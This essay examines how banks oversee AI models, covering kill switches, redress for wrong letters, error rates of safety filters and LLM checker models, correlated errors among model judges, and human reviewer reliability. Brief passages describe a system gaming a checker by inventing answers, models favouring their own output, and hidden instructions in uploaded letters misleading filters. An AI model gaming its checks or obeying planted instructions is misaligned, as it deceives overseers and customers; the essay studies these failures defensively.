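It is hard to tell how many banks have working kill switches for their AI models. Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, bases its headline on a survey that doesn't support it, the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) by the information company Wolters Kluwer. In April, 230 US banking professionals answered the survey's questions, which included "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?"

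| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Regulatory reporting for AI failures | 37.83% |
| Model kill-switch protocols | 34.35% |
| Customer remediation or adversarial attack preparedness (two separate answers) | 27.82% |

The 72% is the sum of the first two rows. Each respondent picked one area, so somebody at a bank with a well-tested switch could still have picked switches as the least prepared. The survey also counted people, and several may work at the same bank. Wolters Kluwer (2026) added to the confusion with a press release that described 34.35% of respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The survey does suggest that bankers worry more about stopping and reporting a failure than about the other two areas, since an even spread of answers would have given the first two 50%.

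A kill switch is no use if nobody notices the fault. Meghji argues in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that the worst case is a drifting model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, and only measurement would reveal that.

### Finding the customers who received wrong answers

Rolling back the software doesn't help customers who already have a wrong letter. If staff find six errors in a sample of 300 replies after the faulty update, they have identified only six of about 1,300 affected customers. So the bank has to search the rest of that week's 65,000 or so unflagged replies for the same fault.

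Once staff have found a fault, finding the other outputs it affected is easier because they know what to look for. If the model left out early-repayment fees, code can recalculate every payoff quote from the affected week and list the ones that don't match. The bank should then write to those customers, honour the lower figure where they relied on it, and refund any costs the mistake caused.

A firm that waited for complaints would miss many errors. A customer who pays $75 too much because of a wrong letter may never find out. Complaints are still a useful early warning, but their number depends on how visible an error is to the customer as well as how common it is.

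### Who answers for the total

Under this view, the accountable executive decides how many errors of each kind the bank will tolerate, pays for sampling and redress, and makes sure that staff can stop the system. Naming her in a policy adds little if another department controls the budget or a supplier controls whether the system can be stopped.

It is not yet settled how much monitoring such an executive needs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a UK parliamentary committee told the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. An executive who relies on a clean weekly sample of 300 letters would want to know whether the regulator considers that enough.

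### When it is acceptable to find out late

Monitoring finds harm after it has happened. In its response to the FSB, MSP Advisory complains that the draft concedes that people can't monitor agents in real time, but then relaxes the control instead of redesigning it. MSP Advisory wants AI overseers that don't make the same errors as the systems they watch.

How much a delay matters depends on the damage that builds up before someone stops the system. That damage is roughly the number of outputs a day, times the share that are wrong, times the cost of each error, times the number of days. For ordinary loan letters after the faulty update, that is 9,350 × 2% × $20 × 7, or about $26,000. Having staff read every letter before release, at $3 each, would cost about $28,000 every day. Monitoring is the better choice for these letters, even if the bank takes a week to notice the problem. The same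 is true of internal summaries that staff use only as background.

Monitoring results is not enough for payments, because it finds errors only after the money has been sent. If an agent sends 1% of 2,000 daily payments to the wrong account, at an average of $5,000 each, the bank loses $100,000 on the first day and may never recover it, even if monitoring catches every error that evening.

The hardship replies also need approval before they go out. The bank already plans to read all 100, which will cost $300 whether it reads them before or after sending them.

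A wrongful credit refusal may never show up in the results a bank monitors. The bank doesn't lend to the applicant, so it never learns whether she would have repaid. Its default figures cover only the people it approved, so they could look excellent even if the model turned away hundreds of good borrowers. Officers can find those mistakes only by deciding the cases again from the records, and they may as well do that before the bank tells the applicants its decision.

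## Which errors checker models miss, and whether a different model catches them

The four views differ first on how good a checker model is. The loan bank calculations so far assume a checker that catches 80% of wrong replies. If real checkers catch 95%, reviewers and samplers have little left to find. If they catch 60%, the bank needs a lot more of both. People who favour checkers suggest fixing a poor score by adding a second model from another company, but that works only if the second model misses different errors from the first.

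### Errors made of genuine parts

Financial text allows mistakes in which every number is real and every sentence sounds normal. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Example | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | A summary gives second-quarter profit as the profit for the half-year | Both figures are in the filing |
| Wrong unit | A table headed "in thousands" shows 4,200, and the summary gives $4,200 | The heading may be a page away from the figure |
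| Wrong sign | A loss of $3.1 million becomes a profit of $3.1 million | Many accounts mark a loss only with brackets |
| Wrong entity | A subsidiary gets its parent company's debt | The figure is correct for the parent |
| Omitted condition | "You can repay early without a fee" | The contract does allow this, but only from 5 July |
| Advice phrased as information | "Most customers in your position move their savings into our bond fund" | The sentence may be true |

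A checker that only looks for the figure somewhere in the source will pass a figure for the wrong period or entity. To catch these errors, it has to work out what the figure refers to. The errors in the last two rows are harder to catch, because the checker has to detect what the reply leaves out or what it nudges the customer to do.

### What safety filters look for

Many of the checkers a bank can buy or download are safety filters, which are models trained to spot harmful text. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of these filters in eight fields, including finance. They collected rules from financial regulators and other bodies, had models with few restrictions write text that broke each rule, and then had models write harmless text on the same topics. The table gives recall and F1 for some of the filters on the finance material. F1 combines precision and recall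 as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Filter | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 82.8% | 64.6% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o used as a filter | 75.6% | 85.9% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 60.6% | 58.5% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53.0% | 64.1% |
| OmniMod API (OpenAI) | 9.1% | 16.6% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

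The scores vary widely, and neither model size nor release date predicts them. IBM's smaller model beat its larger one, and LlamaGuard 4 caught less than LlamaGuard 2. But LlamaGuard 2's recall overstates its performance. Its two scores imply a precision of about 53%, so nearly half of its flags were false alarms.

The recall column gives the share of unsafe or rule-breaking text that a filter flagged, which in finance meant fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering. A filter with 86% recall is good at detecting requests for help hiding the source of cash. A buyer could easily misread that score, because the benchmark doesn't measure whether the filter would catch a payoff figure taken from the wrong account, or a statement that a fee "may" apply when it does.

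Bloomberg staff ran a test closer to financial firms' concerns. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists risks for investment firms, such as leaking confidential information, suggesting market abuse and recommending what to buy. At four events, people tried to make question-answering systems misbehave, and at least three trained annotators labelled most of the results. The researchers ran four open filters on this material, first with their standard instructions and then with instructions rewritten to cover the financial risks.

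The best of the eight set-ups caught 25% of the unsafe answers, and the worst caught almost none. For questions that asked for investment advice, such as "Should I buy SPY today?", seven of the set-ups caught between 0% and 35%. The eighth, Google's ShieldGemma with the rewritten instructions, caught 73%, but it also flagged 32.8% of a separate set of ordinary business questions.

The researchers suspect that rewriting the instructions helped so little because training had already fixed what each filter treats as harmful. These filters are old, and a large general model given the same list of risks would probably do much better. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a general safety filter between the model and the customer is a check on financial content.

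### Miss rates on answers about financial documents

Tests of factual checking give a large general model a question, a source document and an answer, and the model must judge whether the answer is faithful or wrong. In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built such a test from US company filings and found that models without special training struggled to spot wrong answers when the documents were long.

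*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared that benchmark's 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers and found that the wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0. A checker could therefore score well by marking long answers as wrong, without comparing them with the filing.

Chen and colleagues then made a new set of wrong answers to the same questions, in nine categories. They used a separate step to confirm that each answer was wrong, which left 3,654 errors. A language model acting as checker missed the following shares of them.

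| Type of error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Errors in the original benchmark's style | 46.8% |
| Faulty reasoning (two overlapping categories) | 38.2% and 23.6% |
| Drift from the instructions | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Wrong entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong period | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Invented regulatory requirement | 5.3% |

Overall, the checker missed about 22% of the errors, close to the 20% assumed for the loan bank. But the rates for individual error types are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives different ones for the same checker. In that table, the checker missed none of the wrong periods, 10.4% of the unsupported inferences and 27.1% of the wrong entities. The two tables give the same miss rate for wrong numbers, and in both, the first category of faulty reasoning has the highest miss rate of the eight error types they share.

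These results weaken the case for checker models. The checker did well on numbers, which code can often recompute, but worst on reasoning, where code is little help and where advocates most want to use checkers. The low miss rate for invented regulatory requirements does support using checkers, since fixed rules can't anticipate every requirement a model might make up.

In most categories, the more a wrong answer differed from the right one, the more likely the checker was to miss it. It caught swapped figures better than rewritten passages. A bank that tests its checker by having staff change one number in a good letter will therefore probably overestimate how many errors it catches.

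Chen and colleagues also describe an improved checker with 95.6% accuracy, up from 80.2%. Neither figure is very informative, because about 89% of the test answers were wrong, so a checker that flagged every answer would have scored about 89%. The improved checker is also instructed to compare each answer with the correct one, which a live system would not have.

### Newer models and a real chatbot

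In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a Korean university, and KakaoBank named the models they tested. They built conversations from Korean financial documents and planted one error in each of 404 of them, usually by changing a few words. They mixed these with 404 faithful versions and asked each model to identify which conversations contained errors.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
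|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8% | 52.0% |

Llama's recall is high because it flags nearly everything, including about 88% of the faithful answers. The models worth considering as checkers missed 16% to 23% of the errors. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may well miss fewer. However, GPT-5 caught no more errors than GPT-4o did, though it raised far fewer false alarms.

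Cho and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models caught more contradictions involving altered numbers or qualifiers, but hardly improved on those involving altered financial terms. At the loan bank, an error of this last kind would be a letter that describes a deferred payment as waived. The researchers warn that this result may not carry over from Korean to other languages.

In the paper, human assessors read 2,265 answers from a deployed financial chatbot and marked 960 as faulty in some way. Experts then inspected 434 of those and confirmed 224 hallucinations. In 73 of these the chatbot had made up a detail, and in 65 it had answered although the documents it retrieved did not contain the answer. It had given a wrong number in only 22.

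The average miss rate on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many errors of each type its designers included. A checker that is excellent at catching wrong numbers but poor at catching invented details would score well on a test full of altered figures, but it would have done poorly on this chatbot's answers.

As checkers, GPT-5 and the other commercial models also often failed to accept correct refusals, in which the chatbot declined to answer because the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. Suppose the loan bank's software cannot find a contract and the draft tells the customer so. If the checker flags that draft and the system asks for another, the easiest way to pass the check is to make up an answer.

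The model that did best was a small one, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained on 2,624 similar conversations with a short written rationale for each label. On a version of the task with four possible labels, it identified 86.4% of the hallucinated answers, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5 and 44.6% for Qwen3-8B before this training. The same method produced the errors in the training data and most of those in the test data, which surely helped. A bank would have to train a model on its own past errors and test it on later ones to know whether it could match this result.

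### Whether two models make the same mistakes

A miss rate of about 20% would matter less if a second model caught most of what the first one missed. The usual advice is to choose that model from a different company, on the theory that different training data and engineers produce different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that theory on more than 350 models. Using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against a third for random guessing among the three wrong answers to each question. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing.

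Pairs of models from the same developer or built on the same base model agreed on wrong answers more often, which explains some of the overlap. But a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. A bank that picks the best model from each of two companies should therefore expect less protection from the second than the accuracy of each suggests. Accurate models are still the better choice, because two of them make fewer mistakes in total.

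Shared errors do the most damage when a checker solves the problem itself and compares answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The marker counted every mistake it shared as correct, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A grounding check is less exposed to this problem because the checker can read the contract instead of relying on memory, but it can still misread the contract in the same way as the drafting model.

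### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of models loses when its members make mistakes on the same items. The panel had nine models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

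None of the sentences came from finance, but the task is close to the central step of a grounding check, where the two texts are a record and a claim.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member, Qwen3-32B. If the models had made their mistakes independently, with the same individual error patterns, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

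Kohli measured this overlap using the phi coefficient, φ. It is 0 if one model is no more or less likely to be wrong when the other is wrong, and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same items. Across the 36 pairs of models, φ averaged 0.391.

A formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of effective votes. Statisticians need it because interviewing ten people in one household tells them less than interviewing ten strangers. If *k* votes each have the same variance and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is

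(variance of one vote / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With *n* independent votes, it would be the variance of one vote divided by *n*. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

For Kohli's panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

The same formula shows how little each extra model adds at this level of correlation.

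| Models on the panel | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. A firm that automatically released anything its whole panel approved would be relying on the 0.02% rate, but its actual error rate would be closer to 9.1%.

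Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Rewording the question and changing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Giving the more accurate models more weight gained 0.2 points. Using only the best model from each developer gave 1.93 effective votes. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

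The results were similar on other material. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Their scores were 88.7% and 91.2% for choosing the better explanation for an event, and 92.7% and 95.5% for choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5.

The main test probably makes the panel look worse than a bank's panel would look, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the "errors" are therefore defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is better but still far from nine.

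Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, and takes this as a sign that the problem is specific to language models. People may really be more independent than models, but this comparison was bound to favour them because the most common human answer counted as correct. Unlike the models, the people could therefore never all be wrong about an item together.

### What correlation does to a second checker

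Kohli's panel voted by majority, which is not how a bank would normally use two checkers. The bank would stop a draft if either one flagged it, so a wrong reply gets out only when both miss it. If each checker misses a share *p* of wrong replies, the share that both miss is

p² + φ × p × (1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both checkers miss an error if their misses are independent, and the second is the amount correlation adds. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. At φ = 0.39, both miss 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. Once the first checker has missed an error, the second then has about a 45% chance of missing it too, instead of 10%.

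The loan bank's checker misses 20% of the 200 wrong replies each day. The last column shows how many would get past both it and a second checker with the same miss rate.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, at 10% each | Wrong replies a day that pass both at the loan bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 8 |
| 0.161 (Kohli's least correlated pair) | 2.4% | 13 |
| 0.391 (Kohli's average) | 4.5% | 21 |
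| 0.603 (Kohli's most correlated pair) | 6.4% | 27 |
| 1 (always miss the same ones) | 10.0% | 40 |

A second checker with average correlation would cut the wrong replies roughly in half, from 40 a day to about 21, though the bank would expect only 8 if it simply multiplied the two miss rates. Kohli's result shows that a majority vote of similar models is a waste of money, but a second checker can still help when either one can stop a draft. The bank would then have to accept the false alarms of both.

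The correlations in the table also come from a different setting. Kohli calculated them from all wrong verdicts, including false alarms, on everyday sentences. A bank needs the correlation between the checkers' misses on its own wrong replies, which could be higher or lower.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that when two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answer. When they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong. The bank can therefore send a draft to a person when checkers disagree, but it should be cautious about approving a draft because they agree.

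### A judge of a different design

Kohli's nine models are all built in much the same way, so a checker with a different design might fail in different places. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in September and October with newer models.

Researchers compared ordinary language models, which reason and then write a verdict, with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five applied the same written criteria to 5,003 judgments on chemistry answers, health advice, student essays and conversations, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human labels.

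The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. This makes decision models attractive as a first check on 10,000 replies a day, but they were poor as a second opinion. The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. In 96.0% of these verdicts, the language model had made the same mistake, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the mistakes.

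The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which the decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold, cascades with these language models never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, and their main benefit was saving money.

Some of these shared mistakes may not be real mistakes. On the tests with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. All the models might be applying the criteria as written while the raters followed unwritten conventions. For a bank, that would be a fault in the rubric, and adding a second model would not fix it.

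Shared training could also cause different models to miss the same errors. Perplexity's released code for training the Decider uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. A bank that buys checkers from two companies can't easily find out whether one was trained on the other's output.

### Favouritism and hidden instructions

Favouritism can also make both checkers in a pair fail at once. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models rated their own output too highly, and in their own test, models also overrated the output of other models from the same developer. The loan bank should therefore at least avoid checking drafts with the model that wrote them or a close relative. This is easy to do, but Kohli's pairs of models from different companies show that it will not remove most of the overlap in errors.

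The other problem is text written to mislead the checker, such as an instruction in the small print of a customer's uploaded letter. Kang and colleagues added various kinds of misleading text to their test material and found that all the filters they tested remained vulnerable to it. One instruction may mislead both of the bank's checkers if they read the same letter, but a check that never reads the letter avoids this risk.

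### Where independence comes from

A second checker model from a different vendor has been trained differently, but it still receives the same draft, records and question as the first. The bank can change any of these three inputs more reliably than it can choose a model that reasons differently.

Checking against different evidence helps when the retrieved records are wrong. Suppose the search software fetches the contract of another customer with the same surname, and the draft states the fee from that contract. Ten checkers comparing the draft with that contract would all find that it matches. A second check that looks up the contract by account number would find a different fee.

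In *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested six kinds of checker on answers about company filings, with and without a list of extra facts that software had extracted. The best kinds, which included language models, had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.86 without the list. When the list contained errors, the Matthews correlation, a measure of how well verdicts match the truth, fell by 44% to 84% for most of the methods. It fell by only 9% for methods based on embeddings, which compare numerical representations of the meaning of two texts. Each method was scored separately, so the test did not measure how often two of them failed on the same answer. But because a faulty list made most kinds of checker much less accurate, giving one to both of the bank's checkers could weaken both.

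Recomputing the figure from the ledger, as the payoff rule does, is the most independent check where it is possible. The draft's wording cannot affect the recomputed figure, so the only errors the two can share are those in the ledger.

To check meaning, the bank can give the second checker a different task from the first. The first checker reads the draft and the contract and decides whether the contract supports the draft. The second could receive the contract without the draft and answer "What early-repayment fee applies on 30 June, and when does it next change?" It should answer $75, changing to nothing on 5 July. Code then compares those answers with the matching fields in the draft. If the draft has no date for the fee change, the code finds an empty field, so catching the omission doesn't depend on the checker. Because the second checker doesn't see the draft, the draft's fluent wording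 can't influence its answers.

The second checker has to work out something different from the first, since rewording the question made almost no difference to Kohli's panel. Even then, both models could misread the same badly drafted clause. No study described here measures how much changing the question lowers the correlation, so the idea is promising but untested. A small model trained on the bank's own errors, like the one Cho and colleagues built, is also promising. It could be more independent as well as more accurate, but they compared only its accuracy.

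The bank can test this on its own drafts. In the calibration set of 200 wrong drafts, the first checker missed 40. A second checker is useful for how many of those 40 it catches, and its overall recall can be a misleading guide to that. Suppose candidate A catches 85% of all 200 drafts but only 18 of the 40, while candidate B catches 75% of the 200 but 26 of the 40. Adding A would leave 22 wrong drafts undetected, while adding B would leave 14 despite its lower overall recall.

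With only 40 test cases, a gap of eight could be partly luck. The best test cases are the real misses that people find when they sample unflagged replies, because each one has already got past the first checker. At 40 misses a day among 9,350 unflagged replies, a weekly sample of 300 contains only one or two, so the bank would need about seven months to collect another 40.

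## How often human reviewers catch errors

The loan bank's figures so far hold only if reviewers catch every wrong letter they read. The checker flags 650 letters a day, and 160 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, the other 32 go out along with the 40 that the checker missed, so customers get 72 wrong letters a day. If reviewers catch only half, customers get 120. Supporters of human approval expect trained staff to do better than this, while supporters of monitoring expect them to start clicking "approve" without reading. Several experiments are relevant, although few involved bankers.

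### Bankers and recruiters with an AI adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested how professionals respond to advice from an AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public play a lending game. Each player received a small loan that tripled in value, then decided how much to pay back. The players also did timed sums as a stand-in for job performance.

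The researchers used the results to train models that predict who will be a good borrower or employee. A "generic" model used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. Each chose between two applicants, 12 times. A group of 460 had no AI advice, 474 saw grades from the fair model, and 477 saw grades from the generic model and a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid participants according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so ignoring good advice cost them money.

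Participants mostly ignored the model's advice. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues attributed this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found no automation bias.

This weak influence still changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when they worked without AI, but favoured men when they used the generic model, which strongly favoured men. They followed this model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. A small influence on each decision adds up when it always favours the same group. A bank that counted overrides would have found many and might have wrongly concluded that its oversight was working.

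The experiment is most relevant to credit refusals, where officers also assess applicants and can't look up the right answer in a record. It is a poor guide to letters, because a reviewer can check the fee in the contract, while participants couldn't tell from the information on their screens who would repay.

### People checking a model's answers

Reviewing default judgments in court is a task closer to reviewing letters. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers check each case against a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who did this with and without an AI assistant. Unassisted people were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. People who had the assistant caught most, but not all, of its mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its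 wrong ones hurt them. On most requirements, they did at least as well as the assistant alone.

This is the most encouraging result for human approval, because the reviewers were checking specific claims against documents. But catching "the majority" of wrong letters could mean catching only 55% of them.

Researchers measure over-reliance in different ways. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept. The default-judgment study counts a wrong answer only if assisted people accepted it and unassisted people answered correctly. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes and reviewers accept 6 of them, but people working without the model would have got 2 of those 6 wrong anyway. Over-reliance is 6 in 20 by the first measure and 4 in 20 by the second. A bank needs the first figure to work out how many wrong letters reach customers, and the second to work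 out how many of those errors the model's answer caused.

*From Text to Trust* also tested whether a language model's written analysis helps people who are using another model's predictions. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding the analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the predictions, whether they saw it in stages or all at once. The loan bank therefore shouldn't assume that a paragraph of explanation beside each draft will make its reviewers more careful.

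Explanations can also help people catch one kind of error and not another. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked consumers to judge algorithm-assisted credit decisions. Some decisions were wrong because of incorrect data and others because of faulty logic. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* reports that the method of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but the effect varied with the type of error. Bank staff know more than consumers, but an explanation that helps an officer notice a wrong income figure might still not help her notice that the model gave income too much weight.

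### Deference to a finished answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews older evidence that people defer to a machine's answer. In one experiment, people's decisions were no more accurate after they saw an algorithm's score, and in some conditions the racial disparity in those decisions grew. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Deference can fade, as it did among Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice.

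Language models give reviewers new reasons to defer to the software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The loan bank's reviewers are similarly tempted to treat a letter as finished when it reads well and has already passed the payoff rule.

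Some professionals resist AI advice instead of deferring to it. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors who did this, apparently to cope with changing demands on their skills. A bank can't tell in advance whether its own staff will defer or resist. For letters, deference seems the greater risk, since approving takes one click and disagreeing takes work. Deference should do less damage when the reviewer can check a record in seconds, as with a fee, than in a credit decision, where the officer has only her own judgment to weigh against the model's output.

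### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Fading attention explains part of this, but even a fully alert reviewer has reason to let more errors through. Suppose an odd phrase about fees appears in 60% of wrong letters and 2% of correct ones. About a quarter of flagged letters are wrong, so a flagged letter with that phrase has a 91% chance of being wrong. Only about 1 in 230 unflagged letters is wrong, so an unflagged letter with the same phrase has an 11% chance. A reviewer who has learned how often her suspicions prove right will look up the contract for the flagged letter but may not for the unflagged one.

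The evidence for this effect comes mostly from outside finance. In laboratory studies, people who search images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. An article in The Parliament Magazine gives the example of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, which the article argues was long enough for its operator to become complacent. Reading a letter takes more effort than watching a road, so a letter reviewer's attention may fade more slowly.

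At the loan bank, the effect should be small for flagged letters, because reviewers find a real error in a quarter of them. It should be much larger for the weekly sample of unflagged letters, and larger still for payments if only one in several thousand is wrong. Payments are also where advocates of human approval most want to rely on it.

### Fatigue from false alarms

Flagging raises the share of errors in what reviewers see, but it also produces false alarms. Of the loan bank's 650 daily flags, 490 are on correct letters. A reviewer who opens the contract and finds nothing wrong about three times out of four may gradually stop opening contracts.

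A 2022 trading error at Citigroup shows that warnings can be ineffective once people are used to dismissing them. It is one of three large Citigroup errors that human checks failed to stop, none of which involved a language model. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on the morning of 2 May. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion.

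The software should have displayed the order's total value, but a price feed was down. The one field the trader checked used −1 as the price and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Because of the same failure, the most useful warning, about that total, showed only that the value could not be found.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other UK regulator that fined the firm, adds that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the other 646 without scrolling through them. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

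| Control | Value stopped |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | $248 billion |
| 646 warnings that the trader could override | None |
| Final confirmation box | None |
| Checks on arrival in the trading system | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion |
| Staff monitoring the orders | None |
| The trader's own discovery of the error | $24.6 billion |

The firm had sold the other $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

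The law firm Linklaters suggests that the screen may have trained traders to override warnings over time. That is plausible but hard to prove from one incident, since someone who had never seen the pop-up might also have skipped 693 hidden lines. The trader was also checking their own order, so the case is weaker evidence about independent reviewers. It is much stronger evidence for fixed rules, because a hard limit on the order's total value would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013.

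Monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake by opening a different screen, which showed the firm's overall exposure. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in one direction, but instead showed a fast-growing $800 million position in the other.

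### Revlon and the $81 trillion credit

Adding approvers helps only if they know different things. In August 2020, Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full. One person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a more senior third person approved it. They needed to change three fields in the payment software to keep the principal inside the bank, but the trial judge found that all three believed changing one was enough.

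If each of the three approvers had an independent 80% chance of catching the mistake, all three would have missed it less than 1% of the time. But they shared the same false belief about the software, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing, much as Kohli's nine models added up to about two votes. A reviewer at the loan bank who misunderstands how the early-repayment fee works will approve every letter that repeats her misunderstanding, and so will a colleague who went to the same training session.

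Citigroup spent two years in litigation to recover the money after the approval step failed. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, partly because Revlon's loan wasn't due until 2023 and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment (Mayer Brown, 2022).

Two people can miss even an obviously wrong amount, as happened with Citigroup's $81 trillion credit in April 2024. The second official was supposed to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day. Fortune (2025) reports that a third employee spotted the problem in the bank's account balances, and that the bank then took several hours to reverse the credit. According to Quartz, Citigroup described it to US regulators as a "near miss" because no money had left the bank.

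The third employee and the 2022 trader both spotted the error from a figure that the earlier checks had not used. This suggests showing a payment's second approver a different view of the transaction, such as the balance it would leave in the account, instead of a copy of the first approver's screen. A different view would not have helped much with Revlon unless it had shown how much money was about to leave the bank.

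### Planting errors to measure reviewers

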